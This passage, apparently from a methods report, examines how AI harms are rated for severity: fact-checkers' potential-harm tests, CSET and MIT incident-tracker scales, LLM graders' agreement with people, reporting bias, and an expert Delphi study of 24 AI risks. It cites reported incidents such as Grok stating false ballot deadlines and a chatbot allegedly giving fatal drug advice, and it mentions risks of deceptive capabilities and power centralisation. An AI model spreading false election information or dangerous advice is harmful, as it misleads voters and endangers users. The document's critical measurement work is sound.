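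For the 46 claims that passed all four questions, the researchers identified 78 possible consequences, including riots, fraud losses, damage to health and lower trust in the police. One would affect a particular individual, eight individuals in general, ten a specific community, and 39 much or all of society. The researchers could not determine the scale of the other 20.

If a claim passes all four questions, the conditions for harm were present and earlier research had linked similar claims to similar effects. That doesn't mean the claim did harm, or even that it probably would. One fake image showed a man resembling Arsen Ostrovsky, a survivor of the Bondi Beach shooting, having fake blood applied to his face. The image drew antisemitic abuse and threats. The researchers judged that it could have triggered enough abuse to affect his health, but they found no evidence that it had.

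The bar is even lower for gradual effects. A fake announcement that Britons could take only two flights a year counted as a possible influence on climate policy, because repeated claims like this might change attitudes. Some people will consider that too speculative to include in the same total as a scam that could empty someone's bank account.

The method excludes brief fear and anger and counts only injuries that others can verify. So the California mother's lost $5,400 would count, but her five hours of terror probably would not. A deepfake victim's humiliation would count more readily if it led to illness or forced her to move house.

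The answers also depend on judgment. Fact-checkers consider 14 points of evidence, including who saw the claim and how they reacted. Doctoral researchers in Wisconsin who independently studied the method warned that such complex judgments could lead to inconsistent results. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues reviewed the findings to make them consistent but do not report how often fact-checkers agreed before the review.

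### The election claim

Grok's statement that ballot deadlines had passed in nine US states was clearly false, so it passes the first question. It also passes the second if the error could have kept a candidate off the ballot. It probably fails the third, because the relevant audience was the few party officials who handle ballot changes, and they could check the real deadlines and had little reason to trust a chatbot. The statement would fail the fourth question for ordinary voters who believed it.

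Under this method, the claim would therefore probably have limited potential for specific harm. It would still count as one more reason for people to distrust what they read. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues attribute that effect to all 94 substantively false claims in their sample and record it separately.

A small change in the wording could make the claim much more harmful. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that polling stations have already closed, and a million people see it. If 5% of them are eligible voters who still plan to vote, 10% of those voters believe the claim, and 20% of those who believe it stay home, then 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1,000 people lose their votes, a tenth of the number assumed in the opening table.

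If those 1,000 people would have split 55 to 45 between two candidates, one candidate loses a net 100 votes because of the claim, which would matter only in an extremely close race. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues say changing the result of a major election usually requires tens or hundreds of thousands of people to change their votes. By that standard, the false closing time is probably harmless. But if losing a vote is itself a harm, 1,000 people have been harmed, whoever wins. The third question can't be answered until someone decides which of these harms to count.

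### Before and after release

The fact checks are strong evidence against grading content alone. The picture of Maduro would have looked like serious political disinformation to anyone who didn't know he was in custody. Automatic graders can also make consistent mistakes when they lack context. In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) cite research in which toxicity measures flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content, because the measures ignored dialect and culture.

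But developers have to decide what a model may produce before anyone has seen the output, so they have no evidence about an audience and can only predict the answer to the third question in the British method. They also can't recall a picture once users have copied it.

Developers do have some context, because they can see the whole conversation and know how often users make similar requests. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol even in high-severity cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. This helps when a user reveals a violent plan over several messages, but not when a user copies an innocent-looking answer into a scam.

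A reasonable compromise is to grade how bad the harm would be if someone acted on the output, and to record the estimated likelihood and reach separately. For the false closing time, the severity would be one lost vote per person affected. The developer would have to guess the number of people at first, but could replace the guess once researchers found out who saw and believed the claim. For a sexual deepfake, the developer may not get that evidence until after the victim's colleagues have seen the picture, so it has to use the first estimate to decide whether to block the image.

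## Severity ratings in AI incident databases

The editors of an incident database start from a public report that an AI system has hurt someone or nearly done so. They therefore know more about the outcome than a developer grading an output before release, but usually only what a journalist or a lawsuit has disclosed.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether the report describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. The database opened in November 2020 and had collected more than 1,200 incidents by 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET made the first attempt to grade the incidents by severity.

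### One grade for every kind of harm

In 2021 CSET drew up a taxonomy, a list of fields for annotators to fill in about each incident. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and their peers reviewed the results. One field was for the overall severity of harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the definitions and the counts for 100 incidents.

| Grade | Incidents | Harm to people | Harm to property, finances, politics or civil liberties |
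|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 46 | Minor inconvenience | Minor expense, easily remedied |
| Minor | 19 | None specified | Limited damage |
| Moderate | 12 | Injuries but no deaths | Material effects |
| Severe | 6 | A few people gravely injured or killed | Significant disruption of a region or country |
| Critical | 1 at most | Many people killed | Serious disruption of a country or the world |
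| Unclear | 16 | | |

Each definition from "minor" upwards also covers harm that nearly happened, so a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian and one that narrowly misses are both severe. A separate field for whether harm had occurred could have distinguished these cases, but the annotators marked it unclear for 44 of the 100 incidents. They recorded harm in 41 and a near miss in 15.

The definitions also give very different harms the same rating. A broken wrist and a material effect on political interests both count as moderate, and nothing in the taxonomy explains why they should be treated as equally severe.

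The annotators did not apply even the clearest part of the scale consistently. They recorded a loss of life in eight incidents but gave at most seven incidents a grade that allows for deaths, so at least one fatal incident must have a lower grade or none. They may have doubted that the AI system caused the death, but a severity grade is the wrong place to record doubt about causation.

### Severity postponed

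CSET's next framework, set out in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), had no severity grade. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread to a future version, explaining that research on how to measure them was still under way, particularly for intangible harm.

The framework behind CSET's taxonomy sorts cases by whether harm happened at all. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, meaning that harm could plausibly occur in future. The taxonomy's "tangible harm level" field records these distinctions rather than severity. Any injury counts as tangible harm, so a graze and a death are both harm events.

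Annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm, such as discrimination or distress. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI-powered camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball during a match. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might say it distressed the referee or the fans. CSET's annotators did not try to separate intangible harm that had occurred from intangible harm that might have occurred, because the reports rarely had enough detail.

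It was reasonable to postpone severity grades until someone could define them. In the meantime, anyone counting harm events had to give a minor injury the same weight as the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people.

### A language model as the grader

Simon Mylius, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, took up the problem again with a language model as the grader. The result is the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which applies several classifications to every incident in the database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tool worked in April 2025. A version of Anthropic's Claude first summarised the reports of an incident and listed the harms. In a second request, it rated the incident's severity in each category of harm. For this step, the model received only the list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led it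 to misclassify incidents. Any harm it missed in the first step therefore could not affect the ratings.

The scale originally ran from 0 to 10. According to the AI Incident Tracker (2025), Mylius replaced it with five levels in June 2025, tried to remove ambiguities from the definitions and had the tool reclassify every incident. This was the right choice, since mixing old and new ratings would have made changes in the tool look like changes in harm. But anyone comparing figures published at different times still has to check which version of the ratings they use.

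The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 categories of harm. Ten come from CSET, and the tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the tracker, has published descriptions of the severity levels for the original ten, adapted for its survey of 272 experts. Four of the ten are summarised here.

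| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to moderately offensive | None to minor violations |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Highly offensive content to harmful misinformation affecting thousands | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
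| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment to incitement to violence affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Large coordinated attacks to mass radicalisation | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Breakdown of society or of truth and trust | Global democratic collapse |

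Numbers make some of these levels easier to apply than CSET's "material" and "significant" effects, but the scale handles some harms oddly. Lifelong paralysis counts as a "minor" injury, because level 2 covers every serious injury that isn't fatal. A loss of $50 billion has no level, because level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 begins at $100 billion. The top two levels describe disasters, so most incidents fall into the bottom three.

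Level 1 also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the tracker's ratings can't distinguish an incident in which a victim lost $9,000 from one that didn't involve money.

### The four outputs on this scale

The survey's descriptions give the four outputs from the opening section these levels:

| Output | Category | Level | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug advice, one death | Physical | 3 | 2 if the person had survived with serious injuries |
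| Sexual deepfake of one person | Malicious content | 2 or 3 | Whether one victim is enough for "targeted harassment" |
| Cloned voice, $5,400 lost | Financial | 1 | 2 if the loss had reached $10,000 |
| False ballot deadlines | Democratic norms | 1 or 2 | Whether the error counts as interference |

The level for Bowen Wan's death applies only if ChatGPT's advice contributed to it, as her family alleges. The deepfake's level is uncertain because the words "affecting thousands" could apply to harassment as well as incitement. Under privacy, the deepfake would probably be level 2, which covers breaches of identifiable data affecting up to 1,000 people. The victim's distress fits none of the ten original categories, but the tracker's new psychological category covers it and would also cover the California mother's five hours of fear.

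Without that category, the voice-cloning scam is negligible. The average AI-related scam in the FBI's figures, at about $40,000, would be level 2. The year's 22,364 complaints, at $893 million in total, would together be level 4, but the tracker rates incidents one at a time, so it leaves out harm that builds up across many events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives lost jobs as an example of such harm, and small frauds are another. Thousands of them could each get one of the two lowest ratings without the total appearing anywhere.

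Grok's false deadlines might not be in the database. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors that a chatbot's wrong answer is usually not an incident unless someone relied on it or it had another concrete consequence. They count a false video of a candidate as an incident if it leads to an official complaint. Officials complained about Grok too, so an editor could reasonably include or exclude its false deadlines.

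Mylius explains that the levels are not meant to be equivalent across categories, so the table should not be read as a ranking with the death at the top and the scam at the bottom. But the tracker's incident timeline includes a chart of each incident's highest rating in any category, and it lets users select all incidents above a given level. Both features put a 3 for privacy on the same level as a 3 for deaths. Readers who see only the chart will probably assume that the levels are equivalent across categories.

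### How well the grader agrees with people

Early spot-checks suggested that the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. Mylius found that these differences were more common in categories that depend on wording, such as offensive content, than in those that depend on a number.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports of ten incidents and independently rated the severity of each in the ten original categories, giving 100 ratings per reviewer. The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-level difference counts four times as much as a one-level difference.

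The reviewers' kappa for severity was only 0.31, not much better than the 0.25 that pharmacists and physicians reached on real medication errors. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus rating for each item. Several of the eight language models tested agreed with this consensus at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other.

The tracker's website states that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is a low standard because the experts agree so little. The comparison also favours the models, because discussion removes some of each reviewer's mistakes from the consensus. A third person no better than either reviewer would therefore tend to agree with the consensus more than the two reviewers had agreed with each other at first.

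The sample was also small. Most incidents involve only a few kinds of harm, so many of the 100 ratings were probably "negligible", and the kappa depends heavily on the rest. The test did not cover psychological harm, epistemic harm or child sexual exploitation, the categories most relevant to a sexual deepfake.

A model can agree well with people and still classify the same incident differently from one run to the next. The researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three models that agreed best with the consensus on severity, but it was the least consistent, giving the same classification 69% of the time on average across all five taxonomies. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94%.

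The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study, in which it will hold back some human-rated incidents to check later versions of the tool. It describes the full validation article as forthcoming. For now, the pilot supports using a model to sort incidents for people to read, but it is too small to justify relying on any single rating.

Narrower questions may be easier for both models and people. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tested whether a model could pick out incidents matching a specific monitoring question, such as one about injuries from self-driving cars. On that topic, the average kappa was 0.69 between the model and people and 0.56 between people. For AI chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. Each average comes from at most six pairs of raters, and the researchers treat them only as a sanity check. Still, people agreed with one another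 much more on these questions than the MIT reviewers did on severity.

### What the ratings look like

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* analyses the tracker's data on 1,498 incidents as of 10 June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were at level 1 and ten were at level 5.

The ten top-level ratings are hard to believe. Under the survey's thresholds, each incident would have cost at least $100 billion, for a total of at least $1 trillion. The tracker's own thresholds may be lower, or the model may have counted falls in share prices or losses that never happened. The tool records a short justification for every rating, so anyone who wants to use the top-level ratings can read all ten justifications first.

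The large share at level 1 is just as hard to interpret, because it combines small losses with no losses. Many of these incidents were never about money, so the share does not show that 78% of AI incidents do negligible financial harm.

The results also depend on whether an analyst uses the ratings for direct, indirect or inferred harm. Malicious content has the highest ratings for direct harm, but financial harm has the highest for inferred harm.

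### Using only the order of harms

*AI Harmonics* rates severity with a measure called AIH, which is designed for ordinal data and gives each type of harm a score between 0 and 1.

To calculate it, the researchers rank the possible severities from 1 to M and find the share of a category's harms at each rank. They then plot a curve, with the cumulative share of harms on the horizontal axis and the rank divided by M on the vertical axis. AIH is the area under that curve. Each harm at rank k adds its share multiplied by (k − ½)/M, so the whole calculation reduces to:

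AIH = (average rank − ½) / M

The formula averages ordinal ranks, so AIH, like all such averages, depends on how the levels are numbered. The opening section's two chatbots had average levels of 4 and 3.33 out of 5, which give AIH values of (4 − 0.5)/5 = 0.70 for A and (3.33 − 0.5)/5 = 0.57 for B. A scores worse only because AIH always numbers the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, which makes every step the same size.

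The data create a bigger problem. They come from the AIAAIC repository, where experts made 816 annotations in March and April 2024, recording the type of harm and the group it affected. The annotations did not include severity, so the *AI Harmonics* researchers ranked the affected groups instead:

1. Artists and content creators
2. Subjects
3. Business
4. Investors
5. Workers
6. Users
7. Vulnerable groups
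8. Government and the public sector
9. The general public

In this ranking, any harm to the general public is more severe than any harm to an artist, even if the public was only briefly misled and the artist died. The researchers present the order as an example that users can change, but their published results depend on it.

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical harm and one of two psychological categories, both at 0.73. Financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51. These scores reflect who was harmed and do not measure how badly. Solving the formula for the average rank gives about 8.2 for political harm, between the ranks for government and the general public. Physical harm averages about 7.1, close to the rank for vulnerable groups, and financial harm about 5.1, close to the rank for workers.

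The researchers tested the ranking by swapping neighbouring groups at random up to five times. The order of the harm categories hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.97. They also removed up to 80% of the annotations, and the highest and lowest categories mostly stayed in place. These tests show that the results withstand small disagreements and missing data, but larger disagreements can change the results substantially. When the researchers tried every possible order of the groups, the score for political harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Exactly reversing the original order would move political harm from first place to last.

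AIH is also meant to measure severity, not burden, so a set of two incidents and a set of two thousand get the same score if each rank has the same share of incidents in both.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* applies AIH to the tracker's actual severity ratings, which is a much better use of the index. Because the ratings run from 0 to 5, AIH can be converted back into an average rating. The paper also calculates a second index, the relative distance-Gini, which measures how unevenly incidents are spread across levels 1 to 5 when direct, indirect and inferred ratings are taken together.

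| Harm | AIH, direct harm | Average rating it implies | Distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 1.40 | 0.370 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |

The second index reverses the order. The paper suggests that the categories with the highest values, including environmental harm, may deserve a closer look when setting priorities. But the value for environmental harm is high mostly because the database contains hardly any reports of it, which leaves nearly all incidents at level 1. If every incident were at level 1 on all three kinds of rating, the index would be 0.462, almost exactly the value for environmental harm. The researchers caution that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity.

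### What the reports leave uncertain

A severity rating can't be more certain than the incident report it is based on. Paeth and colleagues explain that editors often can't find out how many people an incident harmed, or whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Mandatory reporting would reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it. Companies may not have kept the necessary records, for example, and when the harm is intangible, it is hard to know whether anyone was harmed or only put at risk.

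Even the boundaries of an incident can be unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Many families fell into debt, and the authorities took many children into care. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended. A database could record the scandal as one major violation of rights affecting thousands, or as thousands of smaller incidents, one per family, which a scale with population thresholds would grade much lower.

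The database has separate entries for some accidents involving self-driving systems, but a single entry covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal crashes.

*AI Harmonics* cites Paeth and colleagues for the claim that the database's editors often gave the same incident different severity ratings. Their paper instead describes general variation in how annotators applied the CSET taxonomy that has no severity grade.

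In another of the database's taxonomies, which covers the technical causes of incidents, annotators mark each cause as known or potential and attach the passage that supports it. Severity ratings could handle doubt the same way. Wan's case might be recorded as "physical harm, level 3, known; contribution of the chatbot, alleged". If a court later made findings about the chatbot's contribution, annotators could update that entry without changing the harm rating.

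### Who gets into the database

The incidents in the database are not a random sample of AI harms. Hoffmann and Frase found that, as of March 2023, more than 99% of its reports were in English. Atherton and McGregor expect it to contain too many incidents that are spectacular, come from wealthy countries or involve prominent companies. They expect it to miss harm inside private organisations, harm to marginalised groups and harm that looks like ordinary administration. Hospitals have the same problem with voluntary reports, even though their staff are supposed to file them.

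Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against treating incident counts as safety rates without a defensible denominator, meaning a measure of how much people use each system. Suppose one chatbot has 40 incidents and 800 million users, while another has 5 incidents and 10 million users. The first has eight times as many incidents but a tenth as many per user. Even this comparison is fair only if reporters follow both companies equally closely, and they probably pay more attention to the larger one.

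Editorial decisions also affect the counts. Editors may record a campaign of fake videos as one incident or give some of the videos their own entries. When they merge two names for the same company, its total can rise even though no new harm has occurred.

Severity ratings don't solve these problems, because reporters are more likely to cover severe harm than mild harm, and the difference can change from year to year. In this invented example, AI does exactly the same harm in both years:

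| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harms that occur | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Severe harms that occur | 100 | 100 |
| Share of minor harms covered by the press | 10% | 5% |
| Share of severe harms covered by the press | 40% | 80% |
| Minor incidents in the database | 100 | 50 |
| Severe incidents in the database | 40 | 80 |
| Severe share of all incidents | 29% | 62% |

If reporters lose interest in chatbots' everyday mistakes and start looking for deaths, perhaps after a famous lawsuit, the number of severe incidents in a database could double even though AI systems have become no more dangerous. Rating every incident correctly would not remove this false trend, because it comes from a change in which incidents are reported.

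The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* page reports that the number of tracked incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled between 2023 and 2024. AI use was growing quickly, so some of the increase was probably real, but the database alone can't show how much.

A change in the mix of incidents can also look like a change in severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page reports that toxic and malicious content became more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. But every incident, including car crashes, gets a rating for malicious content. Suppose 20 of one year's 100 incidents are deepfakes and the other 80 involve no malicious content. Then 80% of the ratings in this category are negligible. If 50 of the next year's 100 are deepfakes, the figure falls to 50%, even if no deepfake is worse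 than before. The tracker's incident timeline shows that the mix has changed, and systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents.

Analysts could avoid this error by looking only at incidents that involve malicious content. They would still need a way to tell whether press coverage had changed, such as a yearly survey that asks a random sample of people about the same harm.

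The pragmatic classification framework is more cautious and treats its totals as lower bounds. If reliable reports describe 40 people injured by a certain kind of system in a year, at least 40 people were injured, however many cases reporters missed. If the figure is 60 the next year, the number of injuries may have risen, or more of them may have made the news.

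## One five-level scale in the hands of 272 experts

Mylius designed the incident tracker's severity scale to rate one past event at a time. A team led by Alexander Saeri used a version of it to assess how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk could do worldwide over five years. Their paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds.

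### Spreading 100 points

The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated only risks within their expertise, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over the five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

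In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the researchers then averaged the levels by multiplying each level's number by its share of the points and adding the results. If a risk had 60 points on level 2 and 40 on level 4, for example, its expected severity would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8. Like any average of ordinal levels, this assumes that the steps between levels are equal. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. If the harm is physical, the first risk causes at most 99 casualties, while the second has a 50% chance of killing more than a million people.

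These are the five risks with the highest averages under business as usual:

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
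| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether or not anyone intends the harm. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The five risks have nearly equal averages, but the experts considered a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities much more likely than one from false information.

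The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks were still at or above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, and power centralisation and unemployment with inequality were each at 11%. All 24 risks stayed above 5%.

### Beliefs, not frequencies

Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They use the 10% threshold only to compare risks and warn that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across it.

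The intervals show how much an average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't account for the possibility that most experts misread the scale in the same way. An average also hides disagreement, which was greatest about catastrophic outcomes. The average of 21.5% would be the same whether every expert said 21.5% or half said 3% and half said 40%.

The paper is less cautious about policy. It argues that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, makes the same point by comparing AI with nuclear power and aviation. But engineers in those industries can base their estimates partly on accident records and equipment tests, and nobody has such records for an AI catastrophe.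 The experts' beliefs are a good reason to investigate and take precautions, but their probabilities aren't equivalent to a reactor's estimated failure rate.

Adding up the 24 probabilities would not give an overall chance of catastrophe because, according to the MIT Sloan release, the categories overlap and may affect one another. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons.

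### The price of a life

The scale also has anchors for privacy, in addition to those for deaths, money and democratic norms given in the previous section. Level 1 is a contained leak of basic personal data. Level 2 is a leak of identifiable data affecting up to 1,000 people, and level 3 ("substantial") is one affecting up to a million. Level 4 ("severe") is a leak affecting more than a million people, and level 5 ("catastrophic") is a total surveillance state.

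If harms at the same point on the scale are equally bad, the anchors put a price on a life. The researchers never state one, but dividing the money by the number of people gives it:

| Point on the scale | People | Financial loss | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of "substantial" | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Top of "substantial" | 99 | $100 million | About $1 million |
| Top of "severe" | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
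| Bottom of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The price of a life falls across the "severe" level because that level spans a factor of 100 in money but about 10,000 in deaths. A million deaths has two prices because no level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. In an early draft, "catastrophic" began at $10 billion. Experts who tested the draft thought this was too low, partly because some risks already cost more than that each year, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. That change also multiplied the price of a life at the bottom of "catastrophic" by ten.

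"Casualties" at level 3 probably means deaths, because level 2 already covers severe injuries with no loss of life. Some experts read it that way, including one who wrote of a "1-99 deaths outcome" and another who argued that mitigations couldn't keep deaths from dangerous capabilities below 100. If the word also included the injured, the dollar value per death would change. For example, if one in ten casualties died, $1 million per casualty would be $10 million per death, with no value assigned to the injuries. Governments do put a value on injuries. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) provides for values for preventing injuries that are comparable to its value for preventing deaths.

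The value of a statistical life is the total amount people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

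The American figure of $14.2 million per death is about 14 times the value per death implied by the scale at "substantial" and 142 times the value implied at the bottom of "catastrophic". At the American figure, a million deaths would equal a loss of $14.2 trillion, and a loss of $100 billion would equal about 7,000 deaths. On the scale, a $100 billion loss is catastrophic, but 7,000 deaths are only severe.

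Officials use the department's figure to decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth its cost. It isn't the true worth of a person, and a poorer country could reasonably choose a lower figure. But no single figure could make the deaths and dollars on this scale match, because the scale's dollar amount per death changes from level to level.

### One rating for ten kinds of harm

Mylius had warned that the levels were not equivalent across categories. This would matter less if experts had rated deaths and money separately, but the survey asked for a single distribution per risk. MIT FutureTech explains that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level. A million deaths, a $100 billion loss, and both together therefore all count as level 5.

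The experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm with mitigations, and weapons and cyberattacks a 12% chance. These figures don't show that they expected similar amounts of harm. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 were out of work for a year, the loss would be "catastrophic", even if society as a whole was flourishing. Another rated power centralisation partly by the money investors could lose if dominant companies crushed new AI laboratories. Losses of $100 million to $10 billion made that outcome "severe", the same level as a disaster that kills hundreds of thousands of people.

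Other experts used other columns. One used the democratic norms column for disinformation and surveillance because it seemed the most relevant. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss, and that anchors on the same level may not be equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

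The 272 experts were not asked to trade deaths against financial losses or damage to democracy, whereas the public health researchers who built disability weights did ask people to trade deaths against illness. The study's researchers tested the scale with six people and say that agreeing on its anchors would take a separate Delphi study.

A smaller change, asking experts which column was behind each catastrophic rating, would also have helped by showing whether they were worried about deaths, money or something else. Asking for separate distributions for all ten kinds of harm would have meant up to 480 questions per expert (24 risks × 2 scenarios × 10 columns), which is far too many.

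### How easily $100 billion adds up

The financial threshold is much lower than it sounds. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime, including online fraud, already costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. At that rate it would cost $2.5 trillion over five years, so AI would reach the $100 billion threshold by increasing the total by 4%. The necessary increase would be 20% at the low end of the interval and 2% at the high end.

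A single event that cost $100 billion would be far more unusual. Lukosiute and colleagues put the cost of WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread around the world in 2017, at no more than about $10 billion. The survey asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over five years, but didn't specify whether to add up many small losses or look for one large one. Two experts who agreed about all the facts could therefore answer differently, with one giving cyberattacks a high chance of catastrophe by adding up losses and the other giving them a low chance by imagining a single attack.

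At least one expert added them up and concluded that AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks have already passed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year ($100 billion divided by five). This conclusion appears in several anonymous comments, similar enough that one person may have written them all. But the total includes the full cost of crimes in which AI played a part, even those that criminals would have committed without it.

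Even after 2030, it will be hard to check who was right. Lukosiute and colleagues think the data are too incomplete to measure directly how much AI has added to cybercrime. Defenders also use AI, so it could even reduce the damage overall.

The gap in the scale adds another source of error. Suppose an expert thinks AI-enabled fraud has a 5% chance of costing less than $10 billion, a 75% chance of costing between $10 billion and $100 billion, and a 20% chance of costing more. The scale has no level for the middle range. If the expert counts those losses as "severe", the chance of catastrophe is 20%, but if they round up, it is 95%. One participant asked which category to use for such losses. The researchers knew about the gap but decided against a sixth level because it would have made the survey more demanding.

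At the other end of the scale, the thresholds are too low to be useful. A loss of $10,000 is a sensible boundary for one incident but not for a worldwide risk over five years. One expert noted that a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations could cost that much in a single case. The ratings therefore mostly measure total burden and only weakly reflect how bad the harm is for each person.

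Saeri and colleagues report that their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, within a factor of ten. This is weak support for the exact figures because the platforms define disaster differently. Saeri and colleagues cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The question equates one death with $200 million in losses, which is 2,000 times the amount per death at the lower bound of "catastrophic". Another forecasting project set its threshold at about 800 million deaths, and its forecasters gave much lower probabilities, as one would expect.

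### Harm to AI systems themselves

One of the 24 risks was AI welfare, the possibility of people mistreating AI systems capable of suffering. None of the scale's ten columns covered harm to an AI system, so experts were told in the survey to use the column for human and civil rights and to "adjust for AI systems where appropriate".

It is unclear how anyone could use the rights column to rate harm to AI systems. The column runs from minor restrictions on people's rights to the complete abolition of rights, but AI systems have few if any rights to restrict. Its higher levels also depend on whether thousands or millions of people are affected, so if a company runs a million copies of one model, an expert would have to decide whether to count one victim or a million.

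The 48 experts on AI welfare didn't all rate the same thing. One thought the risk was almost certainly nothing, but that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. Another also worried that people who wrongly believed AI systems had welfare would make bad decisions that harmed humans. A third saw the developers as vulnerable, because they would be responsible for creating a conscious being.

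The averages can't express the first expert's view. Suppose there is a 99.999% chance of no harm and a 0.001% chance of suffering of that enormous magnitude. The worst rating is level 5, so the expected severity is 0.99999 × 1 + 0.00001 × 5 = 1.00004, which is almost the same as the score of 1 for no risk.

Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of the paper's main figures and caution that its low ratings don't mean the experts thought it unimportant. They say the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason. But their headline finding, that each of 24 risks has more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, includes AI welfare, even though the experts didn't agree on what a catastrophe for an AI system would be.

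## Legal thresholds for reporting a serious AI incident

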